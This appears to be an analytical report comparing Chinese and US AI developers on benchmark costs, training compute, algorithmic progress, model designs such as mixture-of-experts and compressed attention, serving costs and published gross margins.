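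Low-cost US models were already ahead in coding in July. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 outperforms GLM 5.2 in coding* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 68.8 on Artificial Analysis' Coding Index, while Luna scored 71.4 and Muse Spark 1.1 scored 71.3. Both US models also cost less per task than GLM-5.2 on the main index. In September, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.1 Sol dominated the cheaper part of the frontier on a separate index, which tests models inside coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex.

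SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, launched a much harder test called GDPx on 1 November. It has 206 tasks in eleven fields where the firm expects the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, finance, law, biology and software engineering. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon came fifth and sixth, with 10.9% and 10.1%, behind four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so no Chinese model can have scored above 10.1%.

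Kan and colleagues found that OpenAI held the whole GDPx cost frontier except for its cheapest end, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash "just barely sneaks in". This fits the view that V4.1 Flash was also close to the frontier in Artificial Analysis' November results, so a small difference in tests or prices could put it on or off the frontier. In both November results, OpenAI held most of the frontier, and Kimi and GLM held none of it.

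### How effort and difficulty change the result

The effort setting can matter as much as the choice of model. In early September, GPT-5.6 Sol cost 50% more at maximum effort than at xhigh and scored two points higher. On the coding-agent index, GPT-6.1 Sol scored three points lower at maximum effort than at xhigh. At xhigh, it scored one point higher than GPT-6 Astra for less than 15% of the cost.

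Comparing models only at their highest settings can make a US model look more expensive than it needs to be, or a mid-priced model look worthwhile when it isn't. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that for every setting of GPT-5.6 Terra, some setting of Luna or Sol scored higher at no extra cost, or equally high at a lower cost. The same comparison across settings matters for any Chinese model, since its real competitor may be a stronger US model at lower effort.

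Failed attempts add more to the cost per solved task when the work is difficult. On GDPx, even the best model fails about four times in five, and a model with half of GPT-6 Astra's success rate has to cost less than half as much per attempt to be cheaper per solved task. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash may well cost that little. Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about two thirds as much per task as Astra on Artificial Analysis' easier index, and at the same ratio on GDPx it would be above that limit.

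## Estimates of training compute and algorithmic progress

Cost-per-task tests measure what customers pay, but judging how cheaply developers train their models requires knowing how much compute each developer used and how capable the resulting models are. By current estimates, Chinese developers have trained models with several times less compute than some US developers used for equally capable models a few months earlier. Part of that saving comes from progress that all developers share. The size of any remaining Chinese advantage depends on figures for US training compute that are mostly guesses. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that the guesses about its models had been too high.

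### DeepSeek V3's $5.6 million

DeepSeek multiplied the hours its chips spent on the final training run by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. The chips were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives this breakdown:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
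| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 hourly rate is an assumption, because DeepSeek ran the job on its own cluster of 2,048 chips. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a range of $1.50 to $3 for such chips. At those rates, the same hours would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

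Some people doubted the number of hours, as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) mentions. A rule of thumb offers a check:

**training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

For V3, multiplying 6 by 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates 3.4 × 10²⁴. To finish in the reported pre-training hours, each chip had to perform about 340 trillion operations a second, which is 23% of its peak speed for the 8-bit arithmetic DeepSeek used. This is within the 15% to 35% range that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to estimate 2.5 million hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. Both checks support the reported figure, but neither is fully independent because outsiders can't verify how many tokens DeepSeek trained on.

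### What the figure leaves out

DeepSeek's total cost of developing V3 was much higher than the $5.6 million for the final run, though nobody outside the company knows by how much. Rough sizes for the missing items are possible:

- **Experiments.** Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up between 10% and 23% of research compute spending at three other AI companies. If DeepSeek's share was similar, its research compute for V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million in total.
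- **Staff.** Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn about $100,000 to $200,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A hundred people in the middle of that range would cost $15 million a year, nearly three times as much as the final run.
- **Hardware.** At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million to buy. It would be wrong to charge all of this to V3, because the cluster could train other models afterwards.
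- **Data.** The sum leaves out the cost of collecting and cleaning the training text. DeepSeek also used one of its R1 models to help train V3, and the sum doesn't include the cost of developing that model.

MiniMax published an even smaller figure, $0.53 million, for the reinforcement learning stage of its M1 model, which took three weeks on 512 H800s (*Buy versus Build an LLM*, 2026). In the twelve months to September 2025, which included M1's release in June, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute, more than 250 times the reported cost of that stage.

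### The same figure for US models

US developers rarely publish chip-hours, but two have for open-weight models. One of them, Meta, used 30.84 million H100 hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, eleven times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3 took. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* rates Llama's performance as comparable to V3's or worse. At $2 an hour, Llama's run would have cost about $62 million.

OpenAI used 2.1 million H100 hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which would cost $4.2 million by DeepSeek's method. That is a quarter less than V3, and gpt-oss-120b scores higher on Epoch AI's ability index. OpenAI released it more than seven months after V3, so it should have been cheaper to train. Still, Chinese developers aren't the only ones who can do a final training run for a few million dollars.

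In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the excitement about V3 by arguing that it fit the existing trend of falling costs, which he estimated at about fourfold a year. He also considered V3 somewhat weaker than the best US models, so he argued that a training cost about one-eighth that of year-old US models would have been normal.

Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, took 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, about eight times the 3.4 × 10²⁴ it estimates for V3. But DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 scored 136.5 on the index, against 130 for the June 2024 Sonnet, so none of the difference can be explained by V3 being a weaker model. Nine months of progress at Amodei's rate accounts for a factor of 2.8 and leaves another factor of 2.8 unexplained. Epoch AI labels the Sonnet estimate "speculative", and if the true figure was a third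 as high, Amodei's rate would explain the whole difference. Amodei ran a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports, but his basic point that training costs were already falling fast is sound.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the rate at which the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls. Researchers can't observe it directly, because developers usually improve their methods and increase their compute at the same time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) separates the effects of these two changes in three steps.

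They began by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one ability scale. The method resembles CAISI's, except that it uses average benchmark scores instead of answers to individual questions. They then assumed a simple relationship:

**ability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

Here k measures how much extra compute increases a model's ability, and b measures the quality of its methods and data. Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share the same training recipe. Three model families met this condition, all from Meta (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), and their average k was 0.168.

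With k fixed at 0.168, they calculated b for each model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of about 6 each year (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168)).

The central estimate of 6 is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. The rate is 4 with Llama 2's k, 5 with Llama's and 20 with Llama 3.1's, and the full range is 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best b instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to about 9.

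### Why estimates range from 3 to 60

An earlier study of models from 2012 to 2023, by Ho and others, found that the compute needed fell about threefold a year. That study measured how well models predict text after pre-training. The sixfold estimate is based on benchmark scores, so it also captures improvements in post-training, including the methods that produced reasoning models.

The highest estimates measure catch-up, meaning how quickly later developers reduce the compute needed to reach a score that someone has already achieved. One disputed analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 estimated a 16-fold reduction a year with one averaging method and almost 60-fold with another. The results for individual score levels ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, which suggests the method is unreliable. A critic argued that inefficient early models such as Grok 3 made later efficiency gains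 look larger than they were. Excluding Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowered the higher average to 44-fold but didn't change the lower one.

Developers who are catching up should progress faster than those at the frontier because they know the goal is achievable, can read about some of the methods and can train on text written by stronger models. Reasoning models do more of their computing when they answer, so a model trained with little compute can still cost more to use.

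Estimated efficiency gains also depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design saves only 10% in a small run but makes a large one four times as efficient. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or only 1.9-fold a year. Their largest runs used about a 300,000th of V3's compute, so they would have missed gains that appear only at scale.

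The result on data also matters for comparing countries, because anyone could download the data sets tested. Better public data therefore doesn't give a Chinese laboratory an advantage over a US one.

### The argument from compute and lag

The main argument for a Chinese advantage in efficiency is that Chinese developers have much less compute than the leading US companies, yet their models have trailed by only seven months on average. If they got the same ability from each unit of compute as the US companies, the argument goes, they should be further behind.

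*Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. It also gives a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's o1, ten times its figure of 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek's R1.

Suppose that a Chinese model matches a seven-month-old US model with a tenth of the compute. General progress during those seven months explains part of the saving:

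**unexplained factor = compute gap ÷ yearly rate^(lag in months ÷ 12)**

| Yearly rate of progress | Saving over seven months | Unexplained part of a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.9-fold | 5.3-fold |
| 6-fold | 2.8-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 9-fold | 3.6-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 16-fold | 5.0-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 60-fold | 10.9-fold | none |

At the two most widely used rates of algorithmic progress, 3 and 6, a factor of about 3.5 to 5.3 remains unexplained. Better Chinese engineering or training on the outputs of US models could explain it. If benchmarks overstate Chinese models' ability, the true lag is longer and the unexplained factor is smaller.

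The catch-up rates of 16 and 60 seem to explain most or all of the puzzle, and they are relevant because matching an older model is a form of catching up. But using them is partly circular, because DeepSeek's models set some of the low-compute records used to calculate the rates. Any Chinese advantage is therefore already included in them.

The lag is uncertain as well. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Chinese models such as Kimi K2.6 were among the strongest open ones, but this isn't strictly a comparison of China with the United States. A four-month lag would leave between 5.5 and 6.9 to explain, while the eight-month lag that CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro would leave between 3.0 and 4.8. Four months may understate the lag, because the average gap was eight index points, about the distance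 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

### A tenth of which compute?

The calculation assumes that the Chinese model used a tenth as much compute as the older US model it matched. People often compare the compute that Chinese and US developers use at the same time instead. That comparison gives a different result, because US developers have usually increased their compute from one generation to the next.

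In Ho and colleagues' equation, ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of ability (0.168 × ln 10) if methods stay the same. The most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year, so they gained that much in about eight and a half months. A developer with the same methods as its US rivals but a tenth of their current compute should therefore trail them by about that long, though the actual average lag is seven months.

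On this reading, the Chinese advantage is only about 1.5-fold, which is within the error because the k values from the three Llama families give predicted lags of six to ten months. The calculation also assumes that US training compute grows steadily, but it sometimes falls. OpenAI used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

A company's research budget also overstates what it spent on training its released models, because most research compute goes into experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released. MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, which let Denain and Wu compare it with OpenAI's. The last column below is the product of Denain and Wu's first two figures.

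| | Research compute | Share for final runs | Spending on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax on research compute but only 15 times as much on final runs. The ratios for Z.ai are 23 and 18. These sums cover all the models each company released, so they don't compare single runs. The high share of MiniMax's research compute spending that went to final runs may come from its video models, since the share falls to about 12% without them.

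A company that follows others should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from published papers and from what has already worked. MiniMax's share fits this, but Z.ai's doesn't. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. If followers save on experiments, their total costs can be low even when their training runs are no more efficient than anyone else's.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that shared knowledge probably couldn't make up for a tenfold gap in compute. US companies can copy open Chinese methods as easily as Chinese companies can copy US ones, and a follower that learned a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it. US companies can also run more experiments, which helps them find better methods. A shortage of compute may lead Chinese researchers to take more risks on compute-saving methods, but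 the article argues that the larger US budgets will probably matter more.

Total spending has since become an even worse guide to training runs. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If an H100 costs $2 per hour and runs at 25% of its peak speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $225 million, or around 0.6% of a year's spending at that quarterly rate.

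### Comparing individual models

Epoch AI pairs estimates of training compute with index scores, which offers the closest thing to a direct comparison of ability per unit of compute. Compute is in units of 10²⁴ operations.

| Model | Release | Compute | Score | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese** | | | | |
| DeepSeek R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 | 142.2 | Confident |
| Qwen3-235B, updated | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.8 | Likely |
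| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | 4.2 | 145.6 | Likely |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Dec 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 | Likely |
| GLM-4.7 | Dec 2025 | 4.4 | 144.6 | Likely |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 | Likely |
| **US** | | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 33 | 142.0 | Likely |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 | Speculative |
| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 4.9 | 140.8 | Confident |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 66 | 150.0 | Speculative |

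R1 is strong evidence of Chinese efficiency. It matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with an eighth of the compute. General algorithmic progress of 3-fold to 6-fold a year would explain a factor of about 1.3 to 1.6 over that time, which leaves a factor of 5 to 6 unexplained.

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute. On the index's scale, Ho and colleagues' k implies that ten times the compute adds about nine points, so K2.5's two-point deficit corresponds to a factor of about 1.6 in compute. Adjusting for this deficit and for general progress reduces the roughly elevenfold difference in compute to a factor of about 3 to 4.

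Those two comparisons rely on estimates for closed US models, a problem that comparing two open models avoids. Alibaba updated Qwen3-235B eleven days before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, and the two models used almost the same compute. Qwen scored five points higher, a gain equivalent to using about 3.5 times as much compute. But in Epoch AI's earlier data, gpt-oss was about level with another Chinese model from that summer, DeepSeek V3.1, which scored one point lower with about a quarter less compute.

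Grok 4 used 86 times as much compute as K2.5 and scored slightly lower, so using it as the US model would make the Chinese advantage look very large. Epoch AI considers Grok 4 inefficient for its size, so the gap mostly reflects one US company's inefficiency. China has large, inefficient training runs too. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max used, by a speculative estimate, about three times as much compute as Qwen3-235B, and it scored a point lower.

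These comparisons are rough. The scores have error margins of several points, at least as large as Qwen's lead over gpt-oss. The compute estimates are more reliable for Chinese models, because anyone can count an open-weight model's parameters and many Chinese developers publish the number of training tokens. The largest errors are therefore probably in the US figures.

Even these estimates are scarce for newer Chinese models. Epoch AI's data from mid-2026 include no training compute figures for Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 or GLM-5.1, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 only in July. The evidence for a training advantage therefore comes mainly from 2025 models and is of little use for judging Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4.

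### Anthropic's figures

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). He added that outside estimates had typically been too high. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some models used far fewer than 10²⁶, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). These figures include post-training (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

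In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, accepted that several of them had probably used less than a third of that. Nesov's original guess is about 52 times Kimi K2.5's 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, but under Anthropic's limit the ratio is at most 17.

If outside estimates for all US models were three times too high, the unexplained factor of 3.5 to 5.3 would shrink to between 1.2 and 1.8. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI and Google haven't published similar figures. Anthropic's word "most" also allows exceptions, and Nesov expects that the company's largest models, such as Fable, used more than 10²⁶.

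McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms. If other developers improved as quickly, algorithms are generally improving faster than older estimates suggest, which would further reduce the unexplained factor. McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, but acknowledged that it can't see their data. Anthropic benefits from being seen as efficient, but McCandlish was arguing for a lower regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation.

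Epoch AI's estimates are uncertain, but in them the differences between US developers are larger than the unexplained gap between the two countries. Grok 4 used at least five times as much compute as most of the 2026 Claude models and more than seven times as much as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher.

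## Model design, chips and the cost of serving

Chinese developers have published several designs that sharply cut the cost of serving a model. Z.ai and MiniMax, which publish accounts, now earn more from their models than they spend on serving them. But US developers can use the same designs, and Chinese developers have fewer and weaker chips to run models on.

A provider pays for a chip whether or not it is busy, so the basic calculation is:

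**serving cost per million tokens = hourly cost of a chip ÷ millions of tokens it processes per hour**

A chip running a model reads the customer's input many tokens at a time, at a speed limited mainly by how fast it does arithmetic. It writes the answer one token at a time, at a speed limited mainly by how fast it can fetch data from its memory. That data includes the model's parameters and the KV cache, a set of stored numbers for each earlier token in the conversation. Providers answer many customers at once so that they share each fetch of the parameters, but each customer's cache takes up memory. A design can therefore save money by reducing either arithmetic or memory use.

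### Mixture-of-experts

A mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek-V3, has many small sub-networks called experts and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3's router picks 16 of 896, according to Moonshot. SemiAnalysis lists 104 billion of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, or 3.7%, as active, meaning they are used for a given token. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so K3 needs roughly 208 billion operations per token. A network of the same size that used every parameter for every token would need about 5.6 trillion.

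That 27-fold saving in arithmetic overstates the benefit, because an ordinary network could match K3's ability with far fewer than 2.8 trillion parameters. The design also saves no memory, because the model may use any of its experts for the next token and the provider has to keep all of them loaded. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 linked chips.

K3 activates many parameters for a Chinese model, twice as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro (49 billion of 1.6 trillion) and more than six times as many as V4.1 Flash does when generating text (16 billion of 552 billion). In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V4.1 Flash roughly matched V4 Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding, with a quarter of the active parameters. That comparison is a better measure of progress than the ones with K3 because the two models are of similar quality.

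### Compressed and sparse attention

Attention is the step in which a model relates the current token to earlier ones. The standard method compares each new token with every earlier token, so both the arithmetic and the cache grow as a conversation gets longer. DeepSeek V4 reduces both:

1. It merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens into one compressed entry.
2. A small scoring network rates the compressed entries for relevance to the current token.
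3. The model applies attention only to the highest-rated entries and to the most recent tokens, which it keeps uncompressed.

Other layers compress the text much more heavily and then attend to all of the compressed version. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needed. The savings are smaller on short requests, where attention is a small part of the computation.

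V4.1 Flash shrinks the cache further by sharing entries between layers and storing them in a 4-bit format. It needs 890 bytes of cache per token, about a quarter as much as V4 Flash and 437 times less than DeepSeek's first model. A million-token conversation therefore takes up 0.9 gigabytes. With the first model's design it would take up 389 gigabytes, more than two of Nvidia's B200 chips can hold. The copy that DeepSeek keeps on disk for later requests is an eighth the size of V4 Flash's, which helps explain how DeepSeek can charge so little for cached input.

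V4.1 Flash also uses less compute per input token than per output token. Most input tokens pass through only the lower half of the network, so they activate 8 billion parameters instead of 16 billion, which nearly halves the arithmetic for fresh input. This suits agent work with a lot of input.

### Linear attention

Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention keeps a fixed-size memory and overwrites parts of it as the model reads, instead of using a cache that grows with the text. Each new token therefore takes the same amount of computation however long the text is.

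A fixed memory can't hold every detail of a long document, so K3 uses this method in 69 of its layers and full attention in the other 24. About a quarter of the layers therefore still need a growing cache, which fits the result for Kimi Linear, an experimental model from 2025. With a million tokens of text, Kimi Linear used up to 75% less memory and wrote up to six times as fast, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Moonshot claims the method gives K3 a similar speed-up of up to 6.3 times. Both speed-ups are best cases for extremely long texts.

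The method makes it harder to reuse earlier work. With an ordinary cache, the provider can keep the entries for the unchanged part of a conversation, but once the model overwrites its memory, the earlier state can't be recovered from it. Moonshot had to develop new caching software for K3, and reports that more than 90% of input in coding work now comes from the cache.

### Low-precision numbers and drafting

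Developers can also store each parameter in fewer bits. K3's parameters would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. The actual size is somewhat more than 1.4 terabytes because only the experts use the 4-bit format, according to SGLang, an open-source project for running models. Moonshot rounded the experts' parameters during the later stages of training so that K3 could adapt to the lower precision.

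This saves memory and time fetching parameters, but it doesn't yet speed up the arithmetic. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that existing chips multiply 4-bit numbers by 8-bit ones no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. Future chips could be a third more efficient at multiplying 4-bit numbers by 8-bit ones.

Speculative decoding also speeds up text generation. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. LMSYS (2026), an open-source group with roots at the University of California, Berkeley, used it to raise K3's speed for a single user from about 113 to 423 tokens a second. The gain is usually smaller when a chip is already serving many users.

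### Can US developers copy these methods?

The LMSYS work combined a drafting method published by DeepSeek with a model from Moonshot, and appeared on the date by which Moonshot had promised to release K3's weights. South Korea's A.X K2 uses DeepSeek's older way of compressing the cache and follows a finding by the Kimi team about the number of attention heads, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI and Google can also use published Chinese methods without disclosing it. DeepSeek, in turn, based V4.1 Flash's cheaper reading on YOCO, a 2024 design from researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University.

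It is harder to establish whether US developers already had equally good methods, because they rarely publish them. The bank UBS estimates that some Chinese models activate at most about 10% of their parameters, against 15% to 30% for some US models, according to TechNode. The US figures are guesses about closed models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a US model that anyone can inspect, activates about 4% of its parameters. It also stores its experts in the same 4-bit format as K3, which was released eleven months later.

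In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire, a fellow at the council, sees V4 as a sign that Chinese laboratories are "largely keeping pace" with efficiency gains that closed US laboratories are also making. By contrast, Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, that Chinese laboratories cut the complexity of attention by an order of magnitude because they had less compute, while US laboratories "initially" applied more compute to an inefficient technique.

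Scarcity has shaped some Chinese designs. The delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model on Chinese chips with less memory than Nvidia's H800, and memory was the main bottleneck. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) describes how Meituan adapted the model to its chips, for instance by making it examine less of the text at each step.

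But this doesn't show that US laboratories lack equivalent methods, and Burke says "initially", so they may have since caught up. GPT-6 Luna's low price also fits McGuire's reading better, because it means OpenAI either can serve a small model about as cheaply as DeepSeek or is selling Luna at a loss. A lead based on published methods lasts only until rivals train their next models, whereas US developers can keep their own methods private for longer.

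### What serving costs before anyone's margin

SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark called InferenceX, which tests the same open-weight models on different chips and calculates hardware costs. The costs below, from SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs*, are for long agent sessions in which each user receives 50 tokens a second, on chips that a large cloud company owns. The last column averages list prices over all the tokens in the heavily cached Task 2 from the CAISI section.

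| Model | Serving cost per million tokens | List price, cached input | Average list price, Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.004–0.015 | $0.003 | $0.018 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | $0.008–0.018 | $0.022 | $0.073 |
| GLM-5.3 | $0.024 | $0.26 | $0.36 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.038–0.114 | $0.30 | $0.64 |

The costs are low because most of the tokens are cached and need little new computation. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of a B200 chip at $1.73 an hour. At that rate, $0.0075 per million tokens, the unrounded low end for V4 Pro, works out to about 64,000 tokens a second per chip.

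SemiAnalysis' sessions may contain a different mix of tokens from Task 2, so the cached-input price is a stricter test. For V4 Pro, GLM-5.3 and K3, even that price is higher than the serving cost. A provider with these chips could sell every token at the cached rate and still pay for the hardware, as long as it kept the chips busy. V4.1 Flash has a much smaller margin. Its off-peak cached price is below the measured cost, and its average price in Task 2 is only just above the top of the cost range. But its costs are falling quickly. In later tests on the same two types of chip, SemiAnalysis found them 40% and 56% lower than in October.

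These tests also help separate cost from pricing. On Nvidia's GB300 system, K3 costs about 3.5 times as much to serve as V4 Pro. In Task 2, K3's list price is about four times V4 Pro's at peak hours and nine times off-peak. K3 is the heavier model, and its higher serving cost accounts for most of the price difference at peak hours but less than half of it off-peak.

Speed affects cost even more than the choice between these models. SemiAnalysis found that V4 Pro, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, cost $0.055 per million tokens on GB300 chips handling about 4,600 requests at once, and $0.098 with about 590. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, which tested the original V4 Pro, reports a cost of $2.10 per million tokens on the same hardware when each user receives 200 tokens a second. A provider may therefore be cheaper because it serves each user more slowly.

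### Margins in the published accounts

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing a service, which for these companies is mainly computing. UBS estimates that most leading Chinese developers earn gross margins of 20% to 40% on API sales, which give other companies' software access to their models. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) and MiniMax's announcement for the same period provide a partial check on this estimate.

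| First half of 2026 | Revenue | Gross margin | Research and development | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | $142 million | 26% | $317 million | $308 million |
| MiniMax | $117 million | 18% | $297 million | $358 million |

Z.ai's margin on API sales alone was 24.6%, within UBS's range. MiniMax's margin of 17.9% is below that range, though MiniMax also sells consumer apps and video generation. MiniMax reports that its margin rose from 12.1% a year earlier. But its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a gross profit of $20.1 million on revenue of $79.0 million for the whole year, which implies that the margin was about 34% in the second half of 2025 and has roughly halved since then.

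Z.ai also reports that its cost per token has fallen by 80% since the start of the year, while its average API price has risen by 101%. If both changes had applied to all its sales, its 2025 margin of 18.9% would have grown to more than 90%. Most of the improvement may have come after June or on the new GLM-5.3-Flash. A growing share of cached tokens would also lower the average cost per token without making the system more efficient.

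SemiAnalysis' cost for GLM would likewise imply a margin above 90% at list prices. Z.ai's actual margin was far lower, probably because real services have idle chips, discounted subscriptions and older hardware. The benchmark shows the cost a well-equipped provider could achieve, so it is a poor estimate of what Chinese developers spend.

Working out how much more efficient Chinese models are requires accurate margins for US companies as well as Chinese ones. Suppose a US model sells for $10 and a Chinese one for $1.50 at a 30% margin, so that the Chinese model costs $1.05 to serve. If the US company's margin is 60%, its model costs $4 to serve, about four times as much. If its margin is 89.5%, the two models cost the same to serve, and the whole price gap comes from the US company's higher profit.

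### Efficiency or subsidy?

UBS's Xiong Wei argues that low Chinese prices come from efficiency. "Chinese model developers aren't subsidizing costs to drive adoption," she said, according to Zhang's *Chinese AI Models Are Winning on Efficiency, Not Subsidies, UBS Securities Says*. She points to the share of parameters that models activate, attention mechanisms that need less compute, better chip scheduling, and lower electricity and land costs.

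The 2026 accounts support her in a narrow sense, since Z.ai and MiniMax charge more than their direct costs. The older accounts support her less. Z.ai's API margin was about zero in the first half of 2025, when Chinese models were gaining their reputation for low prices. MiniMax spent more on providing its services in 2023 than it earned from them, and its margin in 2024 was only 12%.

In the first half of 2026, Z.ai would have needed about three times its revenue to pay for both serving and research, and MiniMax would have needed 3.4 times. Investors cover the difference. Current prices couldn't support these companies at their current size, but that doesn't mean they lose money on each token, because much of the research is for future models.

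Evidence that the government subsidizes AI models is thin. McGuire thinks subsidies probably help DeepSeek keep its prices low, citing its close work with Huawei, but he gives no amounts, and DeepSeek doesn't publish accounts. The evidence is clearer for chipmaking. Blablová and Rahman (2025) report in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that fewer than half of the advanced chips made by China's SMIC work, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC, and that SMIC receives significant state support. That support may lower the price of Huawei's chips without appearing in any model developer's accounts.

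Subsidies to DeepSeek also can't explain why independent hosts, which pay for their own chips, offer its models at similar or lower prices.

### Electricity, busy chips and wages

Cheap electricity explains little of the price gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), based largely on satellite images, describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of computing equipment and an estimated cost of $6.4 billion. If it lasts five years, the capital cost is about $1.3 billion a year. Running the equipment constantly at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $120 million a year, or 9% of the total. Halving the electricity price would save only about 4% of the total.

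Older Chinese chips can cancel the saving from cheaper power. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that Huawei's new Ascend 950DT uses about as much energy per token as Nvidia's GB300, but that the older 910C uses about three times as much. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger uses the 910C and the even older 910B. A chip that uses three times the energy has a 50% higher power bill per token, even if the power is half the price.

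Keeping chips busy matters more. UBS estimates that leading Chinese providers use more than 70% of their chips' capacity, compared with an industry average of 40% to 50%. If so, they need 29% to 43% less chip time per token than the average provider. But leading US providers may do just as well as the Chinese ones.

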